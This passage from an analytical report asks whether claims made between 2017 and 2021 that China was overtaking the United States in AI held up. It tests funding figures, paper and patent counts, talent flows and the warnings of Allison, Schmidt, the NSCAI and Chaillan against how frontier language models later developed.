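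Having the state as a customer may have made the change harder. Police contracts rewarded companies for fitting a system to a particular city's cameras, and the engineers who did that work were not building general-purpose models. Many American companies had little reason to compete for such work. The Belfer Center wrote that the United States had "essentially conceded the race" in face recognition because of concerns about privacy. If so, Chinese success in face recognition was weak evidence about fields where American companies were trying hard to win.

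Those who said in 2018 that China was among the leaders in face recognition, or ahead, were right, but those who took this as evidence that China led in AI as a whole were wrong about the most capable models. Face recognition systems had too little in common with other AI to support that conclusion, and people could have known this at the time.

### What later Chinese AI drew from these companies

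One could still defend the original inference by arguing that the vision companies mattered indirectly, by training engineers and building computing centres that later Chinese developers used. There is good evidence for the claim about engineers. Yan Junjie was a vice-president at SenseTime before he founded the language-model company MiniMax. Yin Qi, a founder of Megvii, became chairman of the language-model company StepFun in early 2026, on the same day that StepFun announced a funding round of more than 5 billion RMB, according to JRJ.

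The evidence on computing is more mixed. TMTPost reports that SenseTime serves four outside developers of foundation models, so other companies do use its infrastructure. In the third quarter of 2026, SenseTime completed a cluster of 10,000 AI chips. But the cluster is for running models rather than training them, and SenseTime built it years after turning to generative AI, so it is hardly a legacy of face recognition. The supercomputers planned in 2018 would be a better example if it were clear how much later developers had used them.

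The vision companies were also only one of several sources of talent. Two of China's most important model developers came from elsewhere, DeepSeek from a hedge fund and Zhipu from Tsinghua University. The vision companies probably helped China build language models somewhat faster once ChatGPT had shown what such models could do. That was a reason to expect China to catch up faster than a country with no such industry, but not a reason to expect it to develop the technology first.

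## The venture funding boom of 2017 and 2018 and its reversal

Early in 2018 the American research firm CB Insights reported that Chinese companies, including SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk, had received 48 percent of the money invested in AI start-ups worldwide in 2017, compared with 38 percent for American companies. Peng (2018) reported in *Chinese Startups Hauled In Half of 2017 Global AI Funding* that China had overtaken the United States for the first time. Journalists were still repeating the figure in December 2019, for example in The Star's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* (2019), although American start-ups had by then been ahead again for a year.

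### How a few deals produced the 48 percent

The 48 percent is a share of dollars and depended on a few very large investments. Peng put the world total at more than $12.5 billion, while MIT Technology Review's *China's AI startups scored more funding than America's last year* gave it as $15.2 billion, citing the same report. China's lead of ten percentage points was therefore worth between $1.25 billion and $1.5 billion. Megvii raised $460 million that year, SenseTime $410 million and CloudWalk $375 million, a total of $1.245 billion. Without those three rounds, China and the United States would have been roughly level.

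The United States led easily in the number of deals, with half of the world's total in 2017, down from 77 percent in 2013, according to MIT Technology Review. ABI Research's *Chinese AI Startups Overtake American Peers for Venture Capital Investments* (2018) separately counted $4.9 billion from 19 investments in China and $4.4 billion from 155 in the United States. The average Chinese investment was about nine times as large as the average American one.

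ByteDance, which owned the news app Toutiao and the video app Douyin, was the best-funded Chinese company in ABI Research's count, having raised over $3 billion. It also had the most funding of any firm on CB Insights' list of 100 promising AI start-ups, 76 of which were American, according to Fortune (2018). ByteDance could reasonably be called an AI company because it used machine learning to choose what each person saw, but its investors were mostly buying a share of some very popular apps. China Money Network (2018) left Toutiao out of its ranking of Chinese AI companies because it considered Toutiao a general technology company that merely used AI. If ABI Research had also left ByteDance out, China's $0.5 billion lead in its count would probably have disappeared.

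A looser definition had the opposite effect. In late 2017 the ride-hailing company Didi and the delivery company Meituan each raised $4 billion and said that some of it would go into AI, according to the South China Morning Post. Anyone who counted both rounds in full would have added $8 billion, more than CB Insights found for all of China. This is how various organizations' figures for 2017 compare:

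| Who counted | Chinese AI start-ups, 2017 | Country in front |
|---|---|---|
| ABI Research | $4.9 billion | China |
| CB Insights | 48 percent of the world total, or $6.0 to $7.3 billion | China |
| EqualOcean | $10.3 billion | Counted China only |
| Tsinghua University | $27.7 billion, or 70 percent of the world total | China |
| OECD | 36 percent of the world total | United States |

The Tsinghua figure comes from China Money Network, which warned that Chinese companies had a record of exaggerating their fundraising. The OECD used data from the company database Crunchbase, as reported in Science|Business' *Total estimated investments in AI start-ups ($ billion), 2011-2017*. It put China's share in 2015 at only 3 percent, so China had risen fast even by the lowest estimate.

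Chinese claims for 2018 were higher still. A state research institute counted $31 billion in AI funding for China in the first half of the year, or 71 percent of the $43.5 billion worldwide. The title of Yicai Global's *China Made Up 75% of World's AI Funding In 2018* (2019) raised that share to 75 percent and applied it to the whole year. The Chinese research firm EqualOcean found $32 billion for all of 2018, but $14.3 billion of that went to Ant Financial, Alibaba's payments affiliate. Ant announced its round in June, so the institute's total probably included it too.

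### The reversal

By EqualOcean's figures, the average investment grew from $29 million in 2017 to $149 million in 2018, which implies that investors put more money into far fewer deals, about 215 compared with about 355 the year before. American start-ups also retook first place in funding in 2018, with $9.7 billion to China's $7.4 billion, according to ABI Research's *China's AI Ambition Gets A Reality Check* (2019). ABI thought that Chinese vision companies had no room left to grow at home and were struggling abroad, and that cheap labour gave Chinese factories little reason to buy AI. It also blamed the trade war.

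Chinese investors were also running short of money. Banks had been selling investment products to savers and passing some of the proceeds to venture capitalists through layers of other funds. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes these structures as the largest source of domestic private funding. New asset management rules restricted them in 2018.

The slump was clear by 2019. *Tracking AI Investment*, a report by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that investment in private Chinese AI companies had roughly quintupled between 2015 and 2017 and then fallen back to near its 2015 level. CSET also counted takeovers, which lowered China's share because they are much more common outside China. In Brookings' *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*, CSET researcher Zachary Arnold rejected media claims that China was outspending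 the United States. American companies attracted $25.2 billion in disclosed investment in 2019, and Chinese companies attracted $5.4 billion.

Funding recovered in 2020, but the Chinese government then made it harder for investors to get their money out. Venture capitalists usually profit by selling their shares after a company lists on a stock exchange. In November 2020 regulators halted Ant's share offering. In 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) and opened an investigation into Didi, which later left the New York exchange. Under a new US law, Chinese companies could also be removed from American exchanges if US inspectors could not check their auditors. Investors in young Chinese AI companies now had much less reason to expect a profitable sale.

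The withdrawal of American investors probably mattered less than these changes. KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors* reported that Americans put over $40 billion into 251 Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, but that sum probably includes other investors' money in the same deals. American investors supplied only 10 percent of China's AI venture capital in 2020, according to *A sharp increase in AI-related venture capitalist investments could transform global economies*, a summary of OECD research.

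In August 2023, President Biden ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, but the detailed rules took effect only in January 2025. The order may have scared off some investors before then, but it cannot have started the decline, which was already well under way when he issued it.

The rows of yearly figures in the table come from different counts, so the ratio within a row is more meaningful than the change from one row to the next.

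| Year | China ($ billion) | United States ($ billion) | US total as a multiple of China's | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 0.9 | ABI Research |
| 2018 | 7.4 | 9.7 | 1.3 | ABI Research |
| 2019 | 5.4 | 25.2 | 4.6 | CSET |
| 2020 | 17 | 42 | 2.5 | OECD |
| 2021 | 17.2 | 52.9 | 3.1 | Stanford's AI Index |
| 2022 | 13.4 | 47.4 | 3.5 | Stanford's AI Index |
| 2023 | 7.8 | 67.2 | 8.6 | Stanford's AI Index |
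| 2024 | 9.4 | 109.9 | 12 | Stanford's AI Index |
| 2025 | 12.4 | 285.9 | 23 | Stanford's AI Index |

The 2025 figures are from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the 2024 figures are calculated from its growth rates. The gap has widened since 2023 largely because American investment boomed; Chinese investment also grew in both 2024 and 2025. Giant rounds were important in this boom too, and OpenAI's $40 billion round in March 2025 was more than three times as large as all private AI investment in China that year. But unlike China's lead in 2017, the American lead does not depend on such rounds. Without OpenAI's, the United States would still have had about 20 times China's total, and 1,953 American AI companies received their first funding in 2025, compared with 161 Chinese ones. OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* gives a narrower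 gap of 14 to 1, with $194 billion for the United States and $13.9 billion for China.

### State funds and company budgets

All these totals cover outside funding for private companies. They leave out what companies spend on their own research and data centres, and usually grants and loans too, as Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) explains for the CSET data. These omissions matter more for China, where the state and large established companies pay for much of the work.

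Chinese officials invest partly through *guidance funds*, which are meant to earn a return and serve government priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is more than the $131.8 billion of private investment that HAI counts for China from 2013 to 2025, but it averages less than $8 billion a year over 24 years. Even with that yearly average added to China's private investment for 2025, the US total would be about 14 times as large. The two Chinese totals may also overlap, because guidance funds often invest alongside private firms.

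Around 2018 some commentators claimed that the Chinese government was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, estimated a few billion dollars for 2018. They had only low to moderate confidence in that number but were more confident that the larger claims were wrong. The Science & Technology Policy Institute, which advises the US government, put guidance fund investment in AI that year at no more than $6 billion.

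Company budgets probably add more than state funds do. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. That is nearly $18 billion a year, well above the total for all private AI investment in China in 2025. American companies clearly spend more from their own budgets, which JPMorganChase estimated at $490 billion for 2025. But those budgets would have to add over $400 billion to the American total to offset Alibaba's alone and keep the ratio at 23 to 1, and other large Chinese companies are also building AI.

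DeepSeek is the clearest example of AI investment that venture data don't include. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades shares by computer, and High-Flyer's profits paid for DeepSeek's research. By 2022 the fund had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia chips. DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, so it had added nothing to China's venture total when its R1 model alarmed American investors in January 2025.

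### Funding as a leading indicator

In 2018 venture funding made China look stronger in AI than it was. Investors chose companies for what they expected them to earn, mostly inside China, from cameras, apps and driverless cars. Vehicles and related technology took 41 percent of the venture capital that went into Chinese AI companies between 2012 and 2020, according to the OECD research. American investors did not foresee language models much better, and vehicles were their largest category too, at 30 percent. But company budgets, which the venture totals leave out, funded some of the most important American work, including Google's on the transformer.

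The optimism of the time led to at least one forecast with a date. China Money Network quoted Kai-Fu Lee as telling a San Francisco conference in September 2018 that America was ahead but that China would "take the lead in five years". This forecast was firmer than those in his book, and it was wrong about the best models. Every frontier model in September 2023 was American.

By 2024 venture totals were misleading in the other direction, understating China's strength. The ratio of 12 to 1 correctly indicated an American lead, but it made China look like a minor competitor just before DeepSeek showed otherwise. Venture totals are a reasonable guide to capability when start-ups do most of the work and depend on outside investors, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. In China, however, hedge fund profits and the revenue of companies such as Alibaba paid for several of the strongest models.

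### What the 2026 financings change

The Chinese funding pattern began to change in January 2026, when two language-model developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong. Listings give earlier investors a way to sell, which may encourage them to back other start-ups. They also remove companies from the private investment data, so successful Chinese AI companies going public could lower China's total.

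Market values are no steadier a guide. Zhipu was worth $95 billion in June, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). In October it was worth roughly $31 billion, about five times as much as SenseTime. If both figures are right, Zhipu's value fell by about two thirds in four months.

DeepSeek's change was larger. In June it raised about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan ($59.2 billion), and Jiang reports that around 20 billion yuan of it came from Liang. He told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent. By 20 November the company had raised nearly $16 billion more, partly from state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The largest contributors were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, followed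 closely by the state-owned mobile operator China Mobile, according to company records cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The round valued DeepSeek at about $91.7 billion.

The two rounds add up to about $23 billion, nearly twice what Stanford HAI counted for all private AI companies in China combined in 2025. DeepSeek can now spend far more, but how much computing power that buys depends on which chips it can get. China's funding total for 2026 will jump even if DeepSeek's models improve no faster than they did when a hedge fund funded the company.

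## Forecasts from counts of papers, patents and researchers

In March 2019 Cady and Etzioni predicted in *China May Overtake US in AI Research* that China would pass the United States in the most-cited 50% of AI papers that year, the most-cited 10% in 2020 and the most-cited 1% by 2025. They were writing for the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle that Etzioni ran. Unlike most forecasts of the time, theirs had both a measure and a date, so it is a good test of what such counts can predict.

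### The Allen Institute's method

Cady and Etzioni started with more than two million AI papers in Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scholarly work. They ranked each year's papers by how often other papers cited them, then calculated the share of the top tenth that had an author in each country. The American share fell from 47 percent in 1982 to 29 percent in 2018, while the Chinese share rose to 26.5 percent. They fitted a straight line to each country's last five years of data and extended both lines. The lines crossed in early 2020 for the top tenth and in 2025 for the top hundredth.

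This projection assumes that the shares would keep changing at the same rate as they did over those five years. It also depends on a rough rule for assigning papers to countries. Any institution with a web address ending in .com or .edu counted as American, including China's Alibaba, and a paper with authors in both countries counted for both. But fewer than 2 percent of Chinese papers had a .com affiliation, so misclassifying Chinese companies probably did not shift the dates much.

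The forecast depended on current trends continuing. Scientific American's *Will China Overtake the U.S. in Artificial Intelligence Research?* included that condition, but The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* left it out, called the assessment "authoritative" and concluded that China was laying the groundwork for "a generational advantage in AI". That conclusion was about much more than papers, and it held up less well than the forecast.

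### How the three dates turned out

The forecast for 2019 was almost certainly right, although later researchers have mostly counted narrower groups of papers than the top half. By Cady and Etzioni's count, China had published more AI papers than the United States since 2006, and CSET found the two countries level in the top 5 percent in 2019. A country that leads in total papers and is level in the top 5 percent very likely leads in the top half.

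CSET later found that China had moved ahead of the United States in the top tenth of papers in 2016, three years before Cady and Etzioni made their forecast. In 2021, papers with authors in both countries made up 28 percent of the American total and about 17 percent of the Chinese total. Because both shares count the same papers, the Chinese total must have been about 1.6 times the American one.

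Not every count agrees. *The state of global AI research*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), put the United States ahead in the top tenth for 2017 to 2022, by 36 percent to 31. ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024 put China ahead, by 33 percent to 24. The passage of time can't explain a change that big, because the two periods share four years. If every year counted equally, the average American share would have had to fall by 36 percentage points between 2017–18 and 2023–24. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions better data on where authors work and a revised classification of fields, which probably account for most of the difference. On balance I think the 2020 forecast was right, though China may have taken the lead earlier than predicted.

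The forecast for the top 1% of papers is harder to check because the closest measure, from Stanford HAI, covers only the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. The top 1% of the roughly 258,000 AI papers published in 2024 would be about 2,600. The United States had 64 of the top 100 in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while China went from 33 to 41. Straight lines fitted to the counts for those four years, the method Cady and Etzioni used, cross late in 2024 and would put China narrowly ahead in 2025. China does better in wider groups, so it had probably passed the United States in the top 1% by then. Etzioni was less accurate when he told GeekWire that China would lead in the "highest-impact papers" within five years, since the United States still had 50 of the top 100 papers of 2023, to China's 34.

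*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) reports a far larger Chinese lead in "high-impact" papers, but I would give it less weight. It also reports that Chinese papers from 2025 averaged about 38 citations and American ones about 15. An average of 38 is hard to believe for papers that had had only months to collect citations. ETO also found that American papers averaged more citations than Chinese papers for 2019 to 2024, 33.9 compared with 22.3.

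| Who counted | Papers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cady and Etzioni | Top tenth, 2018 | 29% | 26.5% |
| ETO, earlier edition | Top tenth, 2017–2022 | 36% | 31% |
| ETO, later edition | Top tenth, 2019–2024 | 24% | 33% |
| Stanford HAI | Top 100, 2021 | 64 papers | 33 papers |
| Stanford HAI | Top 100, 2024 | 46 papers | 41 papers |
| Hung | "High-impact", 2025 | 13–14% | About 48% |

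### Patents

Another claim was that China had filed 2.5 times as many AI patents as the United States in 2018. Granted patents are a stricter measure because an examiner has to approve them, and China's lead in these is even larger. Stanford HAI found that China accounted for 74.2 percent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States for 12.1 percent, a ratio of about six to one. The US National Science Board's *Translation to Impact* (2026), which counts each invention once however many countries grant it a patent, attributes 75 percent to Chinese inventors. The 2018 figure was therefore right about which country had more AI patents.

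A patent count is a much weaker guide to value. Applying abroad costs extra, so companies tend to do it only for inventions they expect to earn money from. Chinese applicants file under 10 percent of their applications abroad, according to *The AI Weekly* (2026), a digest from the bank MUFG. In biotechnology, for example, Chinese inventors had 64 percent of the world's patented inventions in 2024 but only about 4.6 percent of the patents granted in the United States, according to the National Science Board.

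The United States also leads in patent citations. American AI patents received 52 percent of all citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese ones 30 percent. This comparison somewhat overstates the American lead, because more of the Chinese patents are recent and have had less time to be cited. But Stanford HAI also tracked patents by age, and about 44 percent of Chinese ones still had no citations after ten years, compared with 19 percent of American ones.

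But the American advantage in quality is shrinking. The National Science Board found that 2.7 percent of American AI patents from 2010 were among the most-cited 1 percent worldwide, compared with 1.7 percent of those from 2021.

Patent counts are a particularly poor guide to which country leads in language models. A patent has to describe the invention publicly, and the leading American developers now keep most details of how they train their models secret.

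### Where researchers train and where they work

China also produces far more graduates in engineering and computer science than the United States does. But many of them will never do AI research, and a count of graduates doesn't show where the best ones go to work. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) used a narrower group, researchers with papers at the 2018 meeting of NeurIPS, which many experts consider the top AI conference. WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.* reported later research that found China was producing almost half of the world's top AI researchers, even though it still lagged in chatbots.

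This is partly because many of these researchers worked in the United States. CSET's *Voices of Innovation* found that 70 percent of the leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. China was the most common origin, with 50 researchers, followed by India with 14. Of all the leading researchers from abroad, 87 percent were still at an American institution in September 2022. A count of top researchers from China therefore includes many who strengthen American AI research.

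That strength may not last. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the United States was keeping the top Chinese-born AI researchers it already had, but that more of the talented ones seemed to be staying in China from the start. It cautioned that the data on this were limited.

In 2026 Stanford HAI reported that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year alone. The underlying measure is net flow, or arrivals minus departures, so the fall could also come from more people leaving. Net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26 in 2025. If the 89 percent refers to the same series, net flow was about 236 in 2017, so it rose for several years before falling sharply.

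The finding also can't show that China gained the talent the United States lost, because the dataset leaves out talent in China. The effect on the American workforce will be slow. The figures appear to be monthly averages, which would put the peak inflow at about 3,900 people a year. Even that is less than 2 percent of the 220,520 AI authors and inventors the dataset counts in the United States.

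### Why more papers did not mean better models

China passed the United States in highly cited papers roughly when Cady and Etzioni expected, but the frontier models were still American through 2025. One reason is that the companies building the best models publish less of their work. Companies made more than 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI, but they produced 6 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2024, down from 19 in 2022. When a researcher leaves an American university for a company that keeps its results private, the American paper count falls even if the research continues.

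Cady and Etzioni counted only journal and conference papers, which left out some important work. For example, OpenAI put the paper on its first GPT model on its own website, so it would not count under their definition. CSET included preprints, papers that authors post online without waiting for a journal, partly because private AI labs often announce their results that way.

Researchers tend to cite people from their own country, which creates a different problem for citation counts. CSET found that highly cited Chinese papers got 65 percent of their citations from within China. That is two or three times China's share of the world's AI papers, which Hung puts at 21 percent in 2020 and 36 percent in 2025. Chinese papers will therefore collect more citations as the number of Chinese authors grows, even if foreign researchers think no more highly of them than before. Cady and Etzioni saw this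 possibility and planned to study it.

A count also gives the same weight to every paper in the top tenth, a group of about 14,000 in 2018, so a minor improvement to an image classifier could count as much as the design behind a generation of language models. Among companies, State Grid, China's electricity network operator, published more AI articles than Meta between 2019 and 2024, according to ETO, but its articles averaged 10.4 citations each, compared with Meta's 112.2.

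The subjects of the papers were more informative than the totals. Using papers up to 2019, CSET found that China's top work focused on computer vision and its uses in surveillance and industry, while top American work focused on new deep-learning methods, including transformers. The United States also had 51 percent of the papers at 13 leading AI conferences in 2019, and China had 31 percent. Even before ChatGPT came out, these findings were good reason to expect an American lead in language models.

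Comparisons of highly cited papers depend on the method. For 2018 to 2022, CSET found that American researchers produced more of these papers than Chinese researchers in both machine learning and language processing. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which used a different database and selected papers by keyword, found China ahead in machine learning and about level with the United States in language processing.

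### Papers as a slow signal of skill

The counts were better evidence of how many people in China could build advanced AI once somebody had shown how. Writing a highly cited paper usually requires knowing the latest methods and being able to experiment with them, as does developing a language model. China's share of papers at the 13 leading conferences had more than doubled from 13 percent in 2010. By 2024 the country had about 30,000 active AI researchers, according to a study by the company Digital Science, as reported by EducationWorld. When Chinese companies set out to match ChatGPT, they could hire at home, and DeepSeek recruited mostly people who had trained in China.

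Some of the company figures were also a useful guide to later model releases. Alibaba and Tencent published more AI articles between 2019 and 2024 than any companies except two American ones, and in 2025 Alibaba released 11 notable models, more than any developer except OpenAI and Google. But OpenAI, which released the most notable models, was not among the ten companies with the most articles.

Paper counts were also a slow signal. China passed the United States in the top tenth of papers sometime between 2016 and 2020, but DeepSeek's R1 did not appear until January 2025. One case cannot establish a usual delay, and skilled researchers may never produce strong models if they lack money and chips. India published almost four times as many AI articles as South Korea between 2019 and 2024, but South Korea released more notable models in 2025.

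## Warnings from US defence and security officials, 2019 to 2021

Counts of papers, patents and graduates soon became part of an argument about national security. In August 2020 Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Eric Schmidt, then chair of a federal commission on AI, published *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* on the website of Harvard's Belfer Center. The essay cited these counts alongside figures on payment apps, drones and start-ups. Schmidt's commission issued its own warning in March 2021. In October 2021 a former Air Force official went much further and said the contest was already over.

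### A "full-spectrum peer competitor"

Allison and Schmidt called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and national security applications of AI, disagreeing with American security officials who thought it could never be more than a "near-peer". The phrase referred more to using AI than to inventing it. Allison and Schmidt predicted that, on the current trajectory, the United States would keep a narrow lead for five years, and China would then catch up and quickly pass it.

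They grouped their evidence under six headings:

| Heading | Main evidence | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 900 million users of WeChat Pay in China, 22 million of Apple Pay in the United States; DJI's 70 percent of the drone market; Huawei's lead in 5G equipment | Mostly products in use |
| Financial markets | Nine of the 20 most valuable internet companies; half of AI venture capital | Investors' expectations |
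| Papers and patents | China's rising share of cited papers; 2.5 times as many AI patents | Research output |
| Competitions | Wins at Go and in aerial robotics; 84 gold medals to 52 at an informatics olympiad | AI capability, except for the olympiad |
| Talent | 185,000 computer science graduates a year, to America's 65,000 | An input |
| National environment | State support; public acceptance of data collection | Conditions for growth |

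Only the competitions and a few results that Allison and Schmidt discussed under products measured what AI systems could do. For example, they wrote that the Chinese speech company iFlytek regularly beat teams from Google and Microsoft. The result closest to today's language models came from a Stanford test of answering questions about a passage of text, where Chinese teams took three of the top five places, including first. But many leading entries at the time adapted language models that Google had published, so a team could win without knowing how to train such a model from scratch.

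Some of the other evidence had little to do with AI. WeChat Pay is mainly a payment service, 5G is a mobile network technology, and the olympiad tests school students. Allison and Schmidt also wrote that China received half of the venture capital invested in AI in 2018 and the United States 40%. That split matches CB Insights' count for 2017, before American start-ups retook the lead.

The first half of the forecast was right, since every frontier model in August 2025 was still American. The second half has no deadline, but China had not passed the United States by May 2026, when CAISI put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. In 2017 Schmidt thought the two countries might be level by late 2022. Over the next three years, he pushed back his estimate of when China would catch up by about three years.

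### Brain power and computing power

Allison and Schmidt wrote, "In AI, brain power matters more than computing power." This claim was important because they also expected the United States to keep its lead in advanced semiconductors for another decade. If computing power mattered more, that lead would suggest a lasting American lead in AI.

Their evidence for China's brain power was mostly the number of graduates. Later in the same essay, they argued that the brightest 0.0001 percent of people make the difference, and that American companies had recruited more than half of the top 100 AI researchers. So even if brain power did matter more, it was unclear which country that favoured. Much like Kai-Fu Lee, they concluded that China had the advantage in implementation and the United States in breakthroughs.

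OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, published in May 2020, three months before the essay, was already evidence against the essay's claim. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and a very similar design, and it was much more capable mainly because OpenAI had used far more computing power and text. The claim had some basis, since better methods can make up for less computing power, as they later did for DeepSeek-V3. But rivals with more chips can use better methods too, so ingenuity does not make up for a shortage of chips for long.

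Schmidt soon put more weight on computing. In their March 2021 *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, he and Work worried that the soaring need for computing power and data would leave only a few big companies and powerful states able to afford the biggest breakthroughs.

### The National Security Commission on AI

That letter opened the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created through its defence bill for 2019. Robert Work, the former deputy defense secretary, was its vice-chair. The 15 commissioners had been cautious at first. In an interim report of November 2019, they compared themselves, as they tried to predict AI's effect on national security, to nineteenth-century Americans wondering how electricity would affect war.

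The final report was fairly restrained about who led at the time. NSCAI's *Chapter 9* said the leading indexes of AI progress generally put the United States ahead, but warned that the gap was closing quickly. Schmidt and Work described China as a peer in many areas and a leader in some applications. A week before the report came out, Schmidt had told a Senate committee that the United States was "one or two years ahead of China, not five or 10", according to the South China Morning Post's *US China tech war*.

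Safra Catz, a commissioner and the chief executive of the software company Oracle, explained the assessment at an event in April. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NSCAI Commissioners on the Importance of AI and Its Ability to Reshape* reported that the Commission had compared the countries on six components of AI. Catz said the United States led slightly in hardware, algorithms and talent, while China led in data, applications and integration. The components are not equally important for every purpose, and the United States led in the three that later mattered most for language models.

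The Commission's best-known warning, in NSCAI's *Final Report*, was that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to become the world's AI leader within a decade "if current trends do not change". Chapter 9 said China had a "reasonable chance of overtaking" the United States as the leading centre of AI innovation. Neither statement predicted that China would lead, but the headline of Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) presented Chinese dominance as certain without more US investment.

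Catz was more specific, saying that China could overtake the United States in developing algorithms in as little as five years, or maybe ten. She argued this would happen because American researchers shared their work as open-source software. The leading American developers later became more secretive, though mainly to protect themselves from one another and not because of the Commission.

The Commission asked the government to double its non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and suggested spending about $35 billion to revive American chip manufacturing. Schmidt and Work foresaw hundreds of billions of dollars in federal spending in the coming years. The Commission also recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips, partly through export controls on chipmaking equipment.

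### Nicolas Chaillan and the "done deal"

Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's first chief software officer, announced his resignation in September 2021 after three years in the post. In October he told the Financial Times that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years" and that "it's already a done deal; it is already over in my opinion".

The War Zone's *Ex-Air Force Tech Boss Eviscerates Pentagon For Already Losing The AI Race* reported his reasons. He thought that some of the government's cyber defences were at "kindergarten level", that Google was reluctant to work for the Pentagon while Chinese companies worked closely with their government, and that debates about ethics were slowing the United States down. In his resignation letter he had complained that the Pentagon put officers with no IT experience in charge of systems with millions of users.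 He had also pointed to China's much larger population.

Chaillan had spent three years trying to fix the Pentagon's software, so his complaints about it deserve weight. But they were about how slowly the US military adopted technology, and almost none concerned how good Chinese AI was. He may have had better evidence about Chinese AI, because he told The Washington Times (2021) that officials saw classified information that technology workers did not, but people outside the government cannot check a claim that rests on such information.

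He also quickly softened his forecast. On 11 October he told the same newspaper that "we have not lost the war". In a LinkedIn post that Overt Defense's *Former Air Force Chief Software Officer* (2021) quoted beside the original interview, he wrote that he had never said America had lost, only that it would have no chance of winning in 15 years if it did not wake up. That conditional warning is hard to reconcile with "already over". In the same post he still insisted that China was leading in AI at that moment.

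The Army's chief information officer, Raj Iyer, called Chaillan's assessment "absolutely not true", according to Breaking Defense's *‘Absolutely Not True’* (2021). He argued that the United States had the best AI technology, counting the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the rest of the federal government and their industrial partners, but granted that China was very good at using AI to control people. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said that nobody could match the US military in tactical innovation. But he conceded that China had a massive advantage in data on its own citizens and that the Pentagon's culture had to change, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon AI Chief Responds to USAF Software Leader Who Quit in Frustration* (2021).

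Iyer and Chaillan were partly talking about different things. Iyer was counting what American companies had built, while Chaillan was mostly complaining about how little AI the military had managed to use. The United States could easily have had the world's best AI companies and a defence department that was slow to buy from them.

People outside the government were sceptical too. Tech Wire Asia (2021) contrasted Chaillan's claim with a January 2021 report by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, which had found that the United States still held a substantial lead but that China was rapidly closing the gap. The Atlantic Council's *Eye to Eye in AI*, a paper on AI in defence, cited Chaillan's claim but stated that it did not endorse it. The Next Web's *Sorry former Pentagon expert, but China is nowhere near winning the AI* (2021) called the claim laughable, partly because Google was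 worth about 18 times as much as Baidu. The article was right about who led, but market value is another indirect measure of strength in AI. Three years earlier, SenseTime's valuation had made the company look like a sign of Chinese supremacy.

Chaillan was wrong about general-purpose AI. GPT-3 was more than a year old when he spoke, and ChatGPT appeared 13 months later. No public test compares the two countries' military AI, so his claim about the present cannot be checked in that area. The conditional version of his claim cannot be judged until 2036.

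### How the warnings came to support one another

In December 2021 Allison, Klyman and colleagues published *The Great Tech Rivalry*, a longer Belfer Center study of six technologies. They repeated that China was a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in AI, this time without limiting the phrase to applications. They attributed the phrase to Schmidt, thanked him as a reviewer and listed him first among their key sources on AI. They also quoted the Commission, which Schmidt had chaired, and Chaillan's "done deal", without mentioning that Chaillan had since backed away from that claim.

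Schmidt had a part in the 2020 essay, the Commission's report and the 2021 study, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among three separate assessments would have been. Other people also contributed to each, though, and may well have reached the same view independently.

Two measures had moved in America's favour. In 2020 Allison and Schmidt counted five Chinese companies among the ten most valuable AI start-ups, and nine among the twenty most valuable internet companies. In 2021 Allison and colleagues counted three and seven. Their verdict on AI did not change, but they left the line about brain power out of their chapter on AI and added hardware to the kinds of breakthrough that would favour the United States.

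Schmidt's side has since become more guarded. After the Commission closed, he set up the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that continues the Commission's work. SCSP's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rated leadership in AI as "contested", with moderate confidence, and described Chinese models as competing with America's second-tier ones. This is closer to the models' test results, but "contested" could describe almost any gap short of total dominance.

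### The forecasters' interests

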